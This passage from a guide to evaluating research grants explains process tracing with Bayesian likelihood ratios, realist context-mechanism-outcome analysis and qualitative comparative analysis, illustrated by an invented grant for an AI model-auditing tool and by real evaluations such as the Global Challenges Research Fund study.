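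The managers' challenge probably improved that evaluation, but they would have had little reason to question a favorable draft. For the invented grant, both the researchers and the funder would like the first story to be true, so the evaluator should also show the story to people who would not, such as the engineers who built the in-house tool, and ask what she has missed.

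## Process tracing: weighing each piece of evidence

In process tracing, the evaluator works out what evidence should exist if a causal claim is true and what should exist if a rival explanation is true, then looks for both. Political scientists used the method for decades before evaluators took it up. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, recommend starting with contribution analysis, then using process tracing to strengthen its conclusions.

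Suppose the evaluator of the invented grant has not yet seen the developer's internal records. She knows that the developer made audits for hidden objectives compulsory in month 26. She claims that the funded tool contributed to this change.

### The four tests

In a 1997 guide to research methods, the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how certain it is to appear if the claim is true and how hard it would be to explain if the claim were false. Combining these two properties gives four tests.

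| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example for the invented grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The developer's engineers attended a talk by the researchers |
| Hoop | Still possible, and a little more likely | Almost ruled out | The developer's staff had the tool before the change |
| Smoking gun | Strongly confirmed | Slightly less likely | The design document for the new audits names the tool as the reason for them |
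| Doubly decisive | Strongly confirmed, with its rivals ruled out | Almost ruled out | A complete and candid record of the decision lists the tool among the reasons |

Van Evera took his examples from crime. Asking whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the murder is a hoop test. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state is weak evidence of guilt because several million other people were there too. A smoking gun in the suspect's hand just after the shot is strong evidence of guilt. Its absence shows little, because most murderers put the gun away before anyone sees them. A bank's security camera can be doubly decisive, since a clear picture of the robbers' faces incriminates them and clears everybody else.

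Few organizations keep records as good as the bank's, but an evaluator can get much the same effect by combining a hoop test, which could rule out the claim, with a smoking-gun test, which could confirm it.

### Putting numbers on the tests

The four tests are extreme cases, and most evidence falls somewhere between them. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence, covers the whole range:

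posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The evaluator begins with a prior probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. The hoop test is whether the developer's staff had the tool before the change. If the claim is true, she puts the chance of passing at 0.95, leaving 0.05 for the possibility that staff only read the paper about the tool. If the claim is false, she puts the chance at 0.5, since audit teams try many tools that lead to no change. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, which raises the odds to 1.9 and the probability to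 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or 0.66. Failing has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, which lowers the probability to 0.09.

The smoking gun would be a design document that names the tool as the reason. She gives this a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true, because companies often don't write down their reasons, and 0.02 if it is false. Both figures assume that the staff had the tool, since each new probability has to take the earlier evidence into account. Finding the document has a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.02, or 15, and not finding it has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71.

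| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.50 |
| Staff did not have the tool | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Staff had the tool | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Staff had the tool; document found | 28.5 | 0.97 |
| Staff had the tool; document not found | 1.36 | 0.58 |

Not finding the document lowers the probability of the claim by only eight percentage points, because the evaluator never expected to find it. The drop would be even smaller if the developer showed her only a random tenth of its documents, because her search would then be less likely to find the document even if it existed. Her chance of seeing it would be 0.03 if the claim is true and 0.002 if it is false, and not seeing it would leave the probability of the claim at 0.65.

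A probability of 0.97 means high confidence that the tool had an impact, not that it deserves 97 percent of the credit. Befani and Mayne describe the aim as increasing confidence that a program had an impact, which is different from measuring the impact.

### What happens when the guesses change

The evaluator should recalculate the result with other reasonable guesses. Each row below changes one guess and keeps the others the same.

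| Changed guess | Document found | Document not found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Prior of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Prior of 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Staff had the tool if the claim is false: 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Document if the claim is true: 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Document if the claim is false: 0.1 instead of 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

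If she finds the document, no single change to her estimates brings the claim's probability below 0.85. If she doesn't, the probability depends heavily on the prior, so she has learned very little from the evidence. Errors in several estimates can also combine. With a prior of 0.2, a 0.9 chance that the staff had the tool anyway, and a 0.1 chance of a misleading document, the claim's probability is only 0.44 even if it passes both tests.

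A second document can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a memo to the developer's board gives the same reason as the design document. If the memo's author knew the facts independently, another ratio of 15 would raise the probability to 0.998. If the author copied the sentence from the design document, it would appear in the memo whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.97. In an intermediate case, the author copied the sentence but might have removed it if it was wrong. If the sentence would stay in 90 percent of the time when true and 60 percent when false, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.98.

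The hardest number to choose is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, because "false" can cover several rival explanations. When the evaluator guessed 0.02 for the document, she was thinking of a developer that had acted only because of the regulator. But if the managers had already decided on the audits for other reasons and cited the tool afterwards to make the decision look well founded, the document would be as likely as if the tool had been a real cause.

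| Explanation | Prior | Staff had the tool | Document names it | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool was a cause | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.825 |
| The regulator's pressure alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Decision already made, tool cited afterwards | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.156 |

She multiplies across each row and divides by the total of the three products to get the last column. The claim's probability is now about 0.83 instead of 0.97. The document nearly rules out the regulator's pressure as the sole explanation, but it can't distinguish a real cause from a later justification. To do that, she needs different evidence, such as minutes showing whether the managers had decided on the audits before the tool's trial in month 20.

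### Contribution tracing

Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce turned these calculations into an evaluation method called *contribution tracing*. Their 2016 paper, *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, argues that existing theory-based approaches gave evaluators no guidance on what data to collect or how strongly the data supported a claim. In their method, evaluators state a claim about a program's contribution, specify the evidence that would support or undermine it, and test the claim in a symbolic "contribution trial". They apply the method to a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, which Oxfam had evaluated by process tracing in January 2013. The campaign publicized weaknesses in the country's health insurance scheme and proposed alternatives, including tax-funded health care.

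Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, divides the work into three steps: develop a theory detailed enough to test, design the data collection around strong tests, and update confidence in the theory. She finds that theory-based evaluators usually do the first step and skip the other two. They interview people and read documents, then decide what the evidence shows. She would have them first imagine the evidence they would "love to see" (a smoking gun) or "hate not to see" (a hoop), and then look for it. In an interview, the evaluator of the auditing tool would therefore ask for the design document and the date the team installed the tool, rather than ask a manager whether the tool was useful.

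Befani reports that people in her workshops tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns, which helped convince her that the method needed a formal version. The mistake is serious because an evaluator who treats the staff's possession of the tool as a smoking gun will think she has proved the claim when its probability has risen only from 0.50 to 0.66.

Befani expects the method to cost little more than ordinary case studies, though it takes a while to learn. It also requires documents that organizations often keep confidential. An AI developer may be reluctant to show an outsider how it decides when a model is safe to release, so a funder would be wise to agree on access before paying for the evaluation.

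### Are the numbers only guesses?

Nobody has data on how often developers name outside tools in their design documents. Critics object that applying a formula to invented inputs doesn't produce knowledge, and that a figure like 0.97 looks like a measurement when it is an opinion.

The usual reply is that evaluators who don't use numbers make the same guesses. Someone who calls the document "strong evidence" has already judged that it would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false, but a colleague who uses the same words might not notice that they disagree about how unlikely. If she writes down a probability of 0.02, a colleague who thinks it should be 0.1 can say so, and both can see that this would lower the result to 0.85.

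The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman defend explicit probabilities more modestly. In a 2017 article with guidelines for Bayesian process tracing, they acknowledge that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research. They see the numbers as mainly useful for locating the exact point on which scholars disagree and for training researchers to reason more consistently without numbers. They also advise comparing a claim with specific, mutually exclusive rivals, because a vague "not true" creates the problem seen with the later justification in the example above.

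Some researchers express the weight of evidence in decibels, the logarithmic scale used for sound, so that they can add weights instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. On this scale, the staff's possession of the tool counts for about 3 decibels in favor of the claim, and the design document for about 12. If the staff had lacked the tool, its absence would have counted for 10 decibels against the claim. An evaluator who can't defend the individual probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02 may still be able to defend the view that the document outweighs the installation record by a wide margin.

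Befani proposes a compromise in which people state their confidence in words, such as "highly confident" or "practically certain", and a specialist converts the words into probability ranges. This is easier for interviewees and funders, but the ranges are guesses too.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks words are safer than numbers. It doesn't make 0.97 accurate, though, and critics are probably right to suspect a single figure presented without a table of alternatives. Rick Davies, who took a three-day course run by Befani and Stedman-Bryce and recommends their method, pointed out that readers who can't follow the calculation have to trust the evaluator's judgment, even though the method was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. He also wondered how to combine the results for several claims, and what happens to claims the evidence doesn't support.

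### The British capacity study

Many evaluators use the four tests without numbers. The most detailed example in research funding is *GCRF* (2025), a study of the Global Challenges Research Fund for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A team from RAND Europe and Itad produced it in 2024, and DSIT published it in July 2025. The team investigated whether the fund, which was meant to help developing countries, had also improved Britain's own capacity for development research. They tested six hypotheses, each with one alternative.

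| Change in Britain | Cause within the fund | Evidence | Alternative cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers new to development set up equitable partnerships abroad | Small start-up grants | Moderate | Other funders' networking grants | Inconclusive |
| Research on development combined more disciplines | The fund's structure, principles and requirements | Moderate to strong | Outside factors, such as other funding policies | Inconclusive |
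| Researchers adopted fairer partnership practices | Funding requirements, with guidance and peer learning | Strong | A wider emphasis on equity among funders | Weak |
| Universities acted on gender equality, poverty and inclusion | Institutional funding in three-year blocks | Moderate on gender equality; too little to test the rest | National standards | Strong |
| The research system learned more about developing countries | The scope, scale and length of awards | Moderate | Other funders' awards | Strong |
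| Researchers formed new partnerships | The requirement to plan for impact | Weak | Changes in funders' policies | Strong to moderate |

The verdict on start-up grants covers two parts of the fund, and the evidence was stronger for one than for the other. Universities received some of the fund's money as flexible block grants and used part of it for travel, pilot studies and meetings with possible partners. An earlier evaluation had found strong evidence that some projects would not have happened without these small sums, and early-career researchers gained the most. In the rest of the fund, newcomers also formed partnerships, but the team could not tell whether start-up money had played a key role. Early on, programs had to spend so quickly that they tended to return to partners they already knew.

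The team found no relevant examples to test the alternative explanation that other funders' networking money had produced the partnerships. Yet in its annex, under a different hypothesis, an interviewee describes networking events held by the Newton Fund, another British research fund, as this kind of start-up support. The remark was an obvious lead to follow, though it doesn't show that any partnership resulted.

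### How demanding the tests were

The annex lists 38 tests: 13 hoops, 13 straws in the wind, 12 smoking guns and no doubly decisive tests. The hypotheses passed 23 of them and failed 6, and the other 9 were inconclusive. Many of the tests were weaker than their labels implied. One hoop test for the start-up grants was whether the fund gave any, and one for the alternative about other funders' awards was whether other relevant funds existed. A claim has to pass such tests to survive, but almost any rival claim would pass them too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

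Some of the smoking guns were also mislabeled. To show that peer learning had changed how researchers treated their partners, the team looked for interviews in which participants mentioned learning from their peers. But participants would mention this even if their practices had changed for another reason. To show that the requirement to plan for impact had produced new partnerships, the team cited the damage to partnerships when the government cut the fund's budget. That damage is good evidence that the money mattered, but it doesn't show that the requirement produced the partnerships.

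That hypothesis passed all three of its tests, including the supposed smoking gun, but the team rated the evidence for it as weak. The alternative failed a hoop test and was rated strong to moderate. Under Van Evera's rules, both ratings should have been different. The team was probably right to ignore the test result on the requirement, since it had found no direct evidence for the claim. But if evaluators can overrule a test whenever the result looks wrong, the ratings depend on their judgment rather than on the tests.

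The team also treated missing evidence inconsistently. It found no evidence on whether partnerships had grown as much outside the fund as within it, and scored that hoop test a fail. It also found no examples for the alternative about networking grants, but scored that hoop test inconclusive. Inconclusive is the better score in both cases, because the team had mostly searched reports about the fund, which would seldom mention what happened outside it.

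### How far the study reused earlier reports

The team relied mainly on 16 reports from earlier stages of the same evaluation, which a consortium led by Itad had carried out. The team also used four interviews. The annex identifies only two interviewees by number, both from UK Research and Innovation, the agency that distributed more than half of the fund's awards.

It is sensible to reuse reports when a fund has already paid for thousands of survey responses and dozens of case reviews, but several reports that draw on the same survey and interviews are not independent evidence, just as the memo copied from the design document was not. The team called the evidence for many of its tests "triangulated". Some of it did come from separate groups of people, but in other cases the team counted the same item more than once. For example, the finding that some projects would not have happened without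 small grants appears under both a straw-in-the-wind test and the smoking-gun test for start-up grants.

The tests were easier to pass because the team already knew much of the evidence when it set them. It first mapped the evidence it had, then chose its hypotheses partly by how strong that evidence was, and refined the tests so that it could apply them to the available material. DSIT acknowledges that the evidence on the alternatives is less complete because the evaluation focused on the fund. It also published every test with its result, which is more than most evaluations do, so readers can check the verdicts in the annex.

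### Fixing the tests before looking

The evaluator of the invented grant can avoid most of these problems if she follows a few rules before she opens the developer's records:

1. Word the claim and its rivals so that only one can be true. "The regulator's pressure" can be true alongside the claim, but "the regulator's pressure alone" can't.
2. For each test, write down the expected evidence, where to look for it, and its probability under each explanation, with a reason for every number. Date the sheet and give the funder a copy.
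3. Decide what will count as failure. If the developer may withhold documents, a missing document doesn't fail the claim.
4. Give the rivals tests as demanding as the claim's own, and search just as hard for their evidence.
5. Ask someone who would like the claim to be false, such as the in-house engineers, how likely the evidence would be in that case.
6. Trace each item to its origin, and count items with the same origin once.
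7. Report every test, including the failures and the claims that found no support.

In a 2019 article, Fairfield and Charman dispute the need to separate tests written before the search for evidence from those written after it. They argue that new evidence has no special status in Bayesian reasoning, because a document supports a claim to the same degree whether the researcher predicted it or found it by accident. They think that carefully comparing how likely the evidence is under each rival explanation protects well enough against bias.

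They are right about the formula, but the evaluator still has to supply the 0.02. If she has already read a document that pleases the funder, she will easily believe that such a document would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. If she writes the number down before reading the document, it can be just as wrong, but she can't have chosen it to suit the result.

She will also find evidence she did not plan for, and it is worth using. Suppose she comes across an email in which an engineer complains that the new audits exist only because "the boss saw that demo". She can describe this kind of email to two people who know the company but haven't read the one she found, ask them how likely it would be under each explanation, and use their estimates instead of her own. In the report, she should mark the email as a test added after the search began.

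## Realist evaluation: for whom a grant works, and why

Suppose process tracing shows that the auditing tool helped change one developer's policy, but a second developer tried the tool and dropped it. The funder needs to know why the results differed before it decides whom to support next. Realist evaluation is meant for such questions. Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, replace the question of whether a program works with "What works for whom in what circumstances and in what respects, and how?"

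Realist evaluators hold that most programs work only through people's responses to the resources on offer, and they use dental health as an example. Fluoride in the water supply works on everyone who drinks it, whereas a campaign for brushing twice a day works only if people notice the advice, accept it and act on it, and some will find it boring or patronizing. A research grant is more like the campaign, since researchers decide how to use the money and auditors decide how to use any tool they build.

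### How a camera might prevent theft

Tilley (1993), in *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, studied security cameras in car parks in six parts of England. A camera can't physically stop a thief, so he listed nine mechanisms by which it might reduce crime. These are five of them:

- The police catch thieves with the camera's help.
- Thieves stay away because they fear that someone will identify them on tape.
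- Drivers feel safer and use the car park more, so more people are around to notice a theft.
- Staff watching the screens send guards to the right place.
- The warning signs remind drivers to lock their cars and hide their valuables.

Each mechanism works only in suitable circumstances. Greater use can't protect a car park that commuters already fill from morning to evening. Guards can't help if they are far away. Arresting one thief makes a large difference if he commits most of the thefts, but very little if hundreds of people commit one each.

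Tilley used the results to rule out some mechanisms. At a station car park in Lewisham, recorded car crimes fell from 24 between April and July 1990 to 6 in the same months of 1991, after the cameras arrived. The pictures were too poor to identify anyone, and there had been no arrests after 18 months. Arrests therefore can't explain the fall, though thieves' fear of the cameras or drivers' greater care might. The numbers are small, and Tilley had no figures for the rest of Lewisham. In Hull, thefts of cars fell from 27 to 3, while daytime use of the car park rose by only about 9 percent, too little to explain the drop. He could not tell which of the other mechanisms was responsible.

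The mechanism matters to anyone who wants to copy the scheme. If thieves stay away because they fear identification, a few cheap cameras and some signs may be enough for a while. If guards prevent the thefts, the town has to pay people to watch the screens. Effects can also fade as people adapt. In Hartlepool, thefts fell in the car parks with cameras but later began to rise. Pawson and Tilley describe youths elsewhere who had learned how the cameras worked and staged fights in front of them to waste police time.

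### Context, mechanism and outcome

Realist evaluators write their theories as *context-mechanism-outcome configurations*. Each one is a claim that in a given context, a given mechanism is triggered and produces a given outcome. The context includes only circumstances that affect whether the mechanism operates, such as a place, a person's history or an employer's rules.

Evaluators often find it hard to decide what belongs under which heading. Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a mechanism?*, suggest splitting the mechanism into the resource that the program offers and the reasoning with which people respond:

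resource (mechanism) + context → reasoning (mechanism) = outcome

They developed this version while evaluating a program for dying patients at 14 general practices in Britain. Each practice kept a register of patients nearing the end of their lives so that staff could plan their care. The practices registered more patients with cancer than with other illnesses, and the evaluators were unsure whether the relevant context was the care homes, the register or the illnesses themselves. The table shows their answer beside a possible configuration for Lewisham.

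| Part | Register of dying patients | Lewisham car park |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The register | Cameras and warning signs |
| Context | Illnesses other than cancer are often unpredictable | Thieves don't know how poor the pictures are |
| Reasoning | Staff are anxious about registering a patient who seems well | Thieves fear that someone will identify them |
| Outcome | Fewer patients without cancer on the register | Fewer thefts |

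Dalkin and colleagues also object to the common idea that a mechanism either "fires" or doesn't. They compare the staff's anxiety, which varied with experience, to a light with a dimmer switch. An audit team's trust in a new tool probably varies in the same way. A team may trust the tool enough to try it but not enough to delay a release.

### Drafting, testing and refining

The evaluator first drafts configurations from documents, earlier research and conversations with the people who designed and run the program. She then chooses cases for which the configurations predict different results. She mostly compares groups within the program, and evaluators dispute whether this approach can be combined with a randomized trial. She then revises the configurations to fit what she found and tests them again, in the same program or a similar one.

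Unlike an ordinary interviewer, a realist evaluator explains her theory to people and asks them to correct it. Pawson and Tilley describe this as a relationship in which both sides teach and learn. The evaluator might say to the head of an audit team, "I think you tried this tool because you already knew its makers. Is that right?" The team head might answer that she had never met them but needed something that ran within a week.

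People may agree with the evaluator's theory out of politeness. To guard against this, the evaluator can start with an open question, as in contribution analysis, and check the answer against dated records. She can also present at least two rival theories and ask for an example that supports the one the person prefers.

An evaluation of a £15.7 million British aid program shows how much revision may be needed. From 2013 to 2017, the program helped civil servants and parliamentarians in 12 countries to use research evidence. According to BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation*, the evaluators interviewed 567 people in six of the countries over three years. They began with 19 configurations, tested 14 in the second year and reported only five, because they could not study more in depth. According to one of the five, officials were more likely to adopt a new tool if it addressed a problem they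 already recognized and if outside experts developed it with them.

An evaluator can combine realist evaluation with a theory of change. Rolfe (2019), in *Combining Theories of Change and Realist Evaluation in practice*, did this in a study of six community organizations, using theories of change for the overall policies and realist evaluation for narrower questions about causes. He found the combination practical but still difficult. For the invented grant, the theory of change would cover all six links, and the evaluator could use realist evaluation for link 3, adoption by an audit team.

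### England's research partnerships

In 2008, England's National Institute for Health Research set up nine partnerships between universities and local health services to conduct research and get it into use more quickly. The institute gave them about £100 million over five years, and the health service added a similar amount. Rycroft-Malone, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *Collective action for implementation*, studied three of the partnerships, which they called Oakdown, Ashgrove and Hazeldean.

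The study ran from 2009 to 2014. The evaluators explored their initial hypotheses in the first of four rounds of data collection, refined them in the next two and tested them in the last. They conducted 114 interviews, observed meetings and read documents. They report more than 200 participants, a total that appears to include 28 people at a final discussion forum, seven of them from the research team. They ended with five configurations.

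| Context | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The partners' existing relationships and ideas about using research | They interpret what collaboration requires | A lasting preference for either handing over finished research or producing it jointly |
| The partnership's structure, leadership and culture | People have more or fewer chances to connect | Productive relationships, or barriers between groups |
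| Money, staff and tools for putting research into practice | Facilitators make changes easier | New skills, better care and career benefits |
| Competing agendas | People ask what they would gain by taking part | Different degrees of engagement |
| Openness to evaluation | People review their work | The partnership adapts |

The details are more useful to a funder than these general statements. Oakdown's university and health service already worked well together, while a clinician at Ashgrove said it had taken about 12 months to build relationships with local doctors. Facilitators succeeded when hospital staff found them credible, and staff used tools they had helped design, such as a form for assessing the risk of blood clots. Oakdown also persuaded hospitals to take part by choosing projects that helped them meet targets tied to some of their income.

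The three partnerships complicate the argument for good relationships. Hazeldean began without them and had top-down leadership, but Rycroft-Malone and colleagues single out Hazeldean and Oakdown for direct improvements in care. Both ran a series of projects to improve particular services. Ashgrove's leadership was less centralized, yet its direct effects on care were less visible. Existing relationships may still save time.

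Rycroft-Malone and colleagues chose the three partnerships partly because they were willing to help design the study, and partnership members joined the research team. These members could correct an outsider's misunderstandings, but they also had an interest in how the partnerships looked. The evaluators acknowledge that they can't claim the other six partnerships worked the same way.

### Three configurations for the invented grant

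Suppose the funder has now paid for six auditing tools. University groups built two, independent researchers built two, and teams that include a developer's former employees built two. The evaluator drafts three competing explanations of what persuades an audit team to adopt a tool, and each implies that a different kind of grantee has the advantage.

| | University group | Independent researcher | Team with ties to a developer |
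|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Salaries and computing for a thorough test | Two years free of other paid work | Money to adapt the tool to real audits |
| Context | The group has a strong scientific reputation | No employer expects her to publish | Members used to work with the auditors |
| Reasoning | Auditors trust published results | She rebuilds the tool when auditors complain, so they find it useful | Auditors trust people they know and tell them what they need |
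| Expected outcome | Several developers adopt the tool after publication | Auditors adopt it after she makes the changes they asked for | One developer adopts it, perhaps before publication |

The first evidence to collect is when and where each tool was adopted. If an audit team adopted a university group's tool two months before the paper came out, publication can't be the reason. If a tool from a team with personal ties to some developers spread quickly to developers where the team knew nobody, personal trust can't be the whole explanation.

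The evaluator will learn more from unusual grantees than from typical ones. A former employee may have the auditors' trust, know their requirements and have a good publication record, so her success would fit all three explanations. A university group with one former employee and no published results would better test whether personal ties matter, as would a team with ties to the auditors whose tool takes three weeks per model when the auditors have only one week. If none of the six grants is such a case, the evaluator can look among another funder's grantees.

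Suppose she finds that both teams with ties got a trial within a month, but the auditors dropped the slow tool. They kept one from a university group that had no ties but had a written list of their requirements. She would then revise the configuration, because ties seem to help a team get a trial, but auditors keep a tool only if it fits their work. The funder could act on this without favoring former employees. It could ask developers for their requirements, send these to every grantee and pay a go-between whom the auditors trust, much as the English partnerships paid facilitators.

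Six grants are too few to settle the matter, and the next section covers systematic comparison of larger portfolios. The configuration may also stop holding over time, because an audit team that already has a satisfactory tool may not need a second one from another grantee, even one with equally good contacts.

### Common faults and the RAMESES II standards

Renmans and Pleguezuelo (2023) note in *Methods in realist evaluation* that evaluators still disagree about what a mechanism is. According to Rolfe, many studies mistake a program's activities for its mechanisms. If researchers give auditors a demonstration, the demonstration is an activity, and the mechanism is whatever it changes in the auditors' thinking, such as their belief that an audit would take too long.

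Context and mechanism are also easy to confuse, because the same thing can be either. If auditors trusted the researchers before the grant, that trust is part of the context. If they came to trust the tool during a trial, that trust is part of the mechanism. If they trust outside researchers more after a successful audit, that increase is an outcome. Dating each observation usually shows which it is. The evaluators of the British aid program added a separate heading for the program's own activities, which helped them distinguish what the program controlled, such as the length of a course, from what it didn't, such as the trainees' attitudes.

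A configuration can also do little more than restate its outcome. The English study's claim that openness to evaluation leads people to review their work and then adapt is close to the claim that organizations willing to learn will learn. It still has some content, because people can review their work and change nothing. An evaluator can check for this fault by trying to describe a case with the stated context and mechanism but without the outcome, and if she can't, the configuration doesn't explain the outcome.

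Rycroft-Malone and colleagues also had more configurations than cases. Three partnerships can differ in dozens of ways, and an evaluator who knows the results can always find a difference that seems to explain them. The evaluators could compare the many projects and people within each partnership, which reduces the problem. But they had only three partnerships in which to compare features of a whole partnership, such as its style of leadership. An evaluator with few cases should test one or two configurations and treat the others as suggestions for later studies.

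The RAMESES II standards help readers notice these faults. Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2016), in *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations*, consulted a panel of 35 specialists from six countries, who agreed on 20 items that a report should cover. Several of them bear directly on the faults:

- Evaluators should explain how their choice of participants helped them to test the theory.
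- They should label each part of a configuration as context, mechanism or outcome.
- They should report outcomes separately for different groups and explain the differences, instead of giving only an average.
- They should explain how the evidence changed the theory. Wong and colleagues suggest discussing findings that at first seemed to contradict it.

Wong and colleagues also want evaluators to describe and justify their design, and they cite the English study's protocol as a detailed example. Rycroft-Malone, Wilkinson and colleagues (2011) published that protocol, *Implementing health research through academic and clinical partnerships*, while the study was still under way, so readers can compare the plan with the result.

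An evaluator can follow all of these reporting standards and still have a poor theory. The standards set no limit on the number of configurations, for example. But when the parts of a theory are labeled, a reader can see that something is wrong if nearly the same words appear under "context" and "outcome". A funder could require the labels in its contract at almost no cost.

### Porter's criticism

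Better reporting will not be enough if the theory itself causes the confusion. In *Realist evaluation*, a 2015 article on the philosophy of nursing research, Porter argues that researchers struggle to separate context from mechanism at least partly because Pawson and Tilley's model is inconsistent. Among other criticisms, he argues that the model shifts between determinism, in which circumstances settle what people do, and voluntarism, in which people choose freely. He also argues that it treats human agency (people's capacity to choose and act) as part of social structure (the lasting arrangements within which they act).

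In a second article from that year, *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation*, Porter urges evaluators to distinguish clearly between structure and agency and to make their values explicit. He warns that realist evaluation could otherwise contribute to the abuses of "bureaucratic instrumentalism", roughly the efficient pursuit of an organization's goals without asking whether they are good. Pawson replied, and Porter answered him in *Evaluating Realist Evaluation*, which opens by agreeing with the first part of Pawson's reply.

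TASO's *Realist evaluation briefing* reports that in Pawson and Tilley's 1997 book, a mechanism includes both individual reasoning and social structures. This defends them against the charge that they ignored structure, but not against Porter's complaint that they don't keep structure and reasoning apart.

Dalkin and colleagues argue, more practically, that the right level of explanation depends on the question. An explanation of a large social change may have to start with powerful institutions, while an explanation of why a fitness program works can start with how its participants respond. Their formula also separates the resource from the reasoning, which gives evaluators part of the distinction that Porter wants. But their dimmer switch analogy doesn't resolve the dispute about free choice, because circumstances could determine how strongly people respond as easily as whether they respond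 at all.

The dispute affects how an evaluator would study the auditing tool. If a developer bans all outside software on unreleased models, the auditors may admire the tool and still be unable to use it. *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention* (2018) objects that Pawson and Tilley's definition restricts mechanisms to people's thinking and whatever changes it. An evaluator who applied that definition too narrowly might interview the auditors at length about their attitudes and never ask who could lift the ban. Dalkin and colleagues' formula includes the ban under context, but the evaluator still has to look for it.

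Porter's point about values is harder to answer with a better formula. In the three configurations for the auditing tool, success means adoption. A team with close ties to a developer might get its tool adopted most widely and also be the least willing to publish an embarrassing finding. The grant would then work better for the developer than for the public. The evaluator should therefore ask the funder at the start whose benefit counts, and record what each team disclosed as well as who adopted its tool.

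## Qualitative comparative analysis: comparing grants across a portfolio

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) looks for combinations of conditions that successful cases share and unsuccessful cases lack. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in 1987. It is meant mainly for portfolios with too many grants for an evaluator to keep the details in her head but too few for statistics.

Suppose the funder has now paid for 12 auditing tools, and AI developers have used seven of them. The evaluator wants to know what the seven had in common. QCA can find a pattern across the 12 grants, but she still has to study individual cases, as in realist evaluation, to learn why a combination of conditions works.

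### From grants to a truth table

The evaluator first chooses her cases and conditions. The cases must include failures, because a feature shared by every success may be just as common among the failures. The conditions should come from the theory of change. She picks three:

- **E**: the researchers had done earlier work in the same line.
- **U**: a named user, such as the head of an audit team, took part from the start.
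- **O**: the researchers published their code and data openly.

She then scores each grant yes or no on each condition and on the outcome, whether a developer used the tool. A capital letter means the condition is present, and a lower-case letter means it is absent. For example, EUo describes a grant with earlier work and a named user but no open outputs.

Next she builds a *truth table*, which has one row for every possible combination.

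| Combination | Grants | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUO | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| EUo | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| EuO | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Euo | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eUO | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| eUo | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| euO | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| euo | 0 | – | Unknown |

She also sets a threshold, the lowest success rate at which she will count a row as successful. With a threshold of 0.8, the rows that pass are EUO, EUo and eUO.

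Finally, she simplifies these rows with Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements. If two successful rows differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference there and she can drop it. EUO and EUo combine into EU, and EUO and eUO combine into UO. The solution is "EU or UO", which means that in these data a tool gained a user whenever the grant had a named user from the start and either earlier work or open outputs.

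### Consistency and coverage

Ragin's *Set Relations in Social Research* proposes two measures of how well a solution fits. *Consistency* is the proportion of successes among cases with a given combination of conditions. *Coverage* is the proportion of successful cases that had that combination.

Five grants had the combination EU and all five succeeded, so its consistency is 1. There were seven successes, so EU's coverage is 5/7, or 0.71. UO has the same two scores. Together, the two combinations cover all seven successes. Their coverages add up to more than 1 because the three EUO grants count toward both.

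A combination with a consistency of 1 is *sufficient* for the outcome in these data, and a condition present in every success is *necessary*. A named user (U) is necessary but not sufficient, since the eUo grant had one and failed. Earlier work (E) is an INUS condition, as in contribution analysis, because it is a necessary part of the combination EU, but UO is another route to success.

These terms describe a pattern and do not prove a cause. Perhaps auditors join only projects that already look useful, in which case the tool's usefulness would explain both the named user and the success.

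### Scoring by degree

Some conditions don't fit a yes-or-no score. A user who attended two meetings was more involved than one who signed a letter, but less than one who tested the tool every month. In *fuzzy-set* QCA, the evaluator scores each condition from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the point where a case is neither in nor out. A grant's score for a combination is the lowest of its scores for the separate conditions. If X is the score for the combination and Y the score for the outcome, the two measures become:

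consistency = sum of the smaller of X and Y ÷ sum of X

coverage = sum of the smaller of X and Y ÷ sum of Y

Here are three grants scored this way on the combination UO:

| Grant | U | O | UO (X) | Outcome (Y) | Smaller of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **1.5** | **1.7** | **1.2** |

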